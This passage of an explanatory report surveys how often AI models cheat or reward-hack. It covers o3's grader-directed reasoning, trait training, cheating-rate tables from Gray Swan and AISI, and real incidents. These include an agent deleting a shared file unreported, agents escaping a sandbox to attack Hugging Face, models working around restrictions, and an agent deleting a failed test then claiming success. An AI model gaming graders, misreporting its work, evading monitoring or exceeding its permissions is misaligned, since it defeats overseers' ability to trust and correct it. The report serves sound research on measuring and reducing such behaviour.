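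Comparing the late version with the released o3 helps show what later training could repair. On a test that tempted the models to falsify records, the late version misbehaved 95.2% of the time and the released model 0.7%. Metagaming on that test fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. On an impossible coding task, however, metagaming barely changed, going from 62.1% to 58.3%. On a test of whether the model would deliberately underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

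The first result looks like a success for later training, but OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model had become honest for good reasons or had just stopped mentioning the grader. Models can be aware of a grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the model never mentioned grading.

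OpenAI found no sign of the broad malice that MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen. Successful reward hacking was rare during this part of o3's training, so OpenAI's result doesn't contradict their finding that learning to hack can cause wider misconduct. But it shows that a model can reason a great deal about its grader without becoming broadly malicious. Explicit metagaming was also rare in ordinary use, appearing in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses.

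### Training good traits

If bad behaviour can spread from one kind of task to others, good behaviour might too. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by writing criteria for 15 traits, including honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. A language model generated difficult conversations for each trait in areas such as health, law and engineering. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data for one model. A comparison model started from the same point and received the same amount of training, but only on the standard data.

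The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved significantly, in the statistical sense, on 30 tests and declined significantly on three. The model also did at least as well on the tests of science, mathematics, programming and instruction-following.

The benefits extended beyond the subject of the added data. In another run, the extra 5% consisted only of health conversations, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, including tests of deception. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, though it still hacked a lot. Jagadeesh and colleagues began this work partly because OpenAI's models trained with a lot of health data seemed to do especially well on alignment tests.

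The conversations alone didn't produce these gains. Rewarding the traits improved the model's results on seven of ten representative tests, while rewarding general helpfulness and instruction-following on the same conversations produced no significant improvement on any of them. This is good evidence that changing the reward can repair faults well outside the training examples, which counts against the claim that repairs merely move a fault elsewhere. One drawback was that the model became somewhat more cautious, with refusals in everyday chats rising from 1.5% to 2.7%. But it also gave better answers on 19 of 20 tests when only questions that neither model refused were compared.

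The improvement partly survived attempts to undo it. A prompt that encouraged bad medical advice lowered the comparison model's average score on health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trait-trained model's score only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally to a prompt that encouraged good advice.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The trait-trained model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without trait training. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trait training, because the other model had received no reinforcement learning, and ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided some of the same protection.

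### Good aims or a better guess about the grader?

These tests can't show whether the trait-trained model acquired good aims or learned that graders reward honesty, since either would raise its scores on tests of deception and sycophancy. Its lower rate of hacking on impossible coding tasks is also ambiguous, because a model might avoid cheating if it expected the grader to punish it. A model might resist harmful prompts for the same reason.

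Sixteen of the 53 tests used material from real use, which should look less like a test. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, so its improvement wasn't confined to artificial questions. But the average gain on the 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model may have behaved better when it recognised a test, or the artificial tests may just have been harder and left more room to improve. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that awareness of being tested may explain part of the gain.

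The method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 would be a more direct check. Researchers could give two copies of the trait-trained model opposite documents about whether the grader rewards honesty, then see how often each keeps its promises. If both kept their promises, that would be evidence of good aims. If one broke them as often as the late version of o3, the training would have changed the model's idea of what earns a reward more than its reasons for being honest.

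## Are released models cheating less?

Some released models now rarely cheat in tests, and the newest models from Anthropic and Google cheat less than some of their predecessors. But not all models have improved, and the improvement may not fully carry over to ordinary work. Developers also publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell whether KL anchoring, reward-model ensembles or process supervision caused it.

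### From 0.8% to 62.8%

The AI security company Gray Swan launched the broadest recent comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It includes a test of how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

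*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios in 11 environments, with each model attempting every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Cheating in this sense is broader than reward hacking, because an agent can cross a boundary without raising any score.

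| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

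The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least, while the four open-weight models, which anyone can download, had rates between 16.6% and 44.1%. Optimising an imperfect reward doesn't make frequent cheating inevitable, since several leading models don't cheat often. Developers' choices evidently matter a great deal. The results are still consistent with the residue claim, because even the best model cheated sometimes.

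Small differences in the table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to GPT-6.2 Sol's or Gemini 4 Neon's. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

### A thousand chances to cheat

According to a passage from Gray Swan in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, "the rate to aim for is very close to 0%" because agents have many chances to cheat each day.

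Suppose an agent cheats on 0.8% of its opportunities, each independent of the others. Over a thousand opportunities, it will cheat about eight times on average, and the probability that it never cheats is $0.992^{1000}$, or about 0.03%. After 87 opportunities, it is more likely than not to have cheated at least once. To have even odds of never cheating in a thousand opportunities, it would need a rate of about 0.07%, less than a tenth of the best score in the table. Over the same thousand opportunities, an agent with a rate of 4.1% would cheat about 41 times on average, and one with a rate of 62.8% about 628 times.

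However, real work may not resemble the average scenario. A model that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 also scores 0.8%. It would cheat about 200 times if all thousand chances came from that one scenario, and never if none did. A company whose agents do one kind of work should therefore look at the results for the most similar environment, which Faisal says are free to download.

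A company could probably live with eight deleted files if it had backups, but eight falsified safety tests could be disastrous.

### Are newer models better than older ones?

Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences between companies. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Google's fell from 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to between 8.0% and 19.5% for its Gemini 4 models. Flash models are built to be fast and cheap, which may explain part of Google's drop.

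An earlier test found less progress. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which covered five models on hacking exercises with explicit rules. A Chinese news report, 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% (54) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% (60) |
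| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The differences among the three OpenAI models are small enough to be due to chance. The drop from 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol in Gray Swan's test isn't evidence of a trend either, because the tasks and definitions of cheating differ.

AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that training techniques strongly shape the behaviour. This is evidence against the simplest version of the growth claim, that stronger models cheat more often. But AISI warned that the harm could grow even if models cheat at the same rate, because stronger models may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect.

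The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, is more pessimistic. Its September review, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), concludes that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models do so in more sophisticated ways. METR, an independent evaluator, had already reported the problem in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), which described models from several developers altering tests or scoring code on tasks METR had designed to resist cheating.

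Rogero wrote the review before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, so it doesn't contradict Gray Swan's results. Cheating can also become rarer and more sophisticated at the same time. Sophisticated cheating makes the measured rates harder to trust, because a monitor that misses it will record an improvement when models have only become better at hiding it. AISI treats its own figures as lower bounds for this reason.

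A further weakness of developers' own reports is that a model may have trained on situations like those in the test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training and how a test that tempts the model to misbehave related to the model's training. It added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

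Critics were unconvinced. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that GPT-6 Astra came out less than two months after GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI probably trained them similarly. If so, it would have needed new techniques to fix serious reward hacking so quickly. Another post, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, argues that some of the model's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. The timing is a reason to ask what changed, but release dates can't show how OpenAI trained either model. Gray Swan's result for GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence because an outside company ran the test, though it concerns a later model.

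### Were the failures of 2026 caused by reward training?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have come between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had dropped its plan to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

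Training that rewards task completion too strongly may have caused those faults, but the press accounts don't identify a cause. The episode still matters for interpreting trends, because if developers hold back their worst models, cheating rates will be lower for released models than for all the models they train. A decline could then come from stricter release decisions as well as from better training.

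In October, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal but suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. Working around restrictions is what we would expect from a model rewarded in training for completing tasks whatever the obstacles. But a model could also misunderstand a restriction or fail to realise that a website was real, so here too the link to training is only suspected.

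Faisal reports that in July, OpenAI agents taking a benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. The agents were evidently pursuing a score, but the incident doesn't show which part of their training taught them to do so.

Anthropic has shown that bad training environments can cause this kind of behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August study in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, cheated on many kinds of graded task. It also chose to hack when the researchers recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack. This makes reward training a plausible cause of the real incidents, but because Hacker Opus was trained only on the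 worst environments, we can't tell from it how much flawed environments contributed to an ordinary model's behaviour.

### Do low rates hold outside tests?

Anthropic warns that models may behave better in its audits when they recognise a test. This is a particular concern with reward-seeking models. Anthropic adds that differences between models may partly reflect which scenarios its researchers happened to find, since they tailored many of them to particular models.

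Results from Hacker Opus suggest that tests can also overstate the problem. On tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to misbehave on such requests by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. If released models have learned the same association between grading and misbehavior, they may cheat more in a test than in a conversation where nothing looks like a grader. But much of an agent's real work also looks graded. For example, a programming agent usually has tests to pass.

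*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. About 2% of the sessions (roughly 170) contained severe attempts to evade monitoring, and about 2% contained severe misrepresentations of success. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then said the conversion was complete.

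These rates aren't directly comparable with Gray Swan's, because a session may contain many chances to cheat or none, and Zhang's headline figures cover only severe cases. The rates do show that such behaviour also occurs outside scenarios built to provoke it.

User complaints show the variety of failures but not how common they are. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 incidents reported in public posts. An automatic classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests, and it rated 121 of the 3,607 as severe. The reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has verified them or knows how many sessions had no problems.

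Users can't rely on an agent to tell them whether it cheated. In AISI's experiments, models didn't reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

### What would developers have to disclose?

None of these results shows whether KL anchoring, ensembles or process supervision reduced cheating, and the few public training details don't show it either. Lambert describes recipes with no KL penalty from Moonshot AI and from the team behind GLM-5, now called Z.ai, and TechRadar lists both developers among those with cheating rates in double figures. The missing penalty may not explain those rates, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish comparable recipes for their newest models and may have trained them without a penalty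 too. The companies also differ in their training data, their environments and how thoroughly they look for loopholes.

To credit or blame one measure, outsiders would need to know how a developer used it and what happened in an otherwise identical run without it:

| Measure | Details of the training run | Comparison run |
|---|---|---|
| KL anchoring | Beta for each kind of task, and when the reference policy changed | Same run with beta at zero, using the same rule for when to stop |
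| Reward-model ensemble | Number of models, what training they shared, and how their scores were combined | Same run with one reward model that takes as much computing power as the ensemble |
| Process supervision | Which steps earned rewards, who or what judged them, and whether this included the chain of thought | Same run with rewards only for results |

Developers would also have to say how much of the training used human preferences, since an ensemble of preference models has no effect where automatic checks supply the reward. Some measures work better together, as Coste and colleagues found with ensembles and KL penalties, so tests that remove one measure at a time could miss part of the benefit.

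An outside evaluator should then test both versions on private tasks written after training ended, and report how often each version appeared to recognise a test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) shows one way to make such tests resemble longer jobs. It gave 13 models tasks that required several tool operations and included opportunities to skip a check or tamper with the evaluation, and it linked some of these tasks into chains.

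The comparison would need many more test runs than a typical benchmark. If one version cheats 2% of the time and the other 1%, an evaluator needs about 2,300 independent test runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Developers would also have to repeat the training, since two training runs with identical settings can lead to different exploits. Doing this at the largest scale would be very expensive, so it is more realistic to ask for several smaller training runs of each kind, plus one full-scale comparison to check that the result holds.
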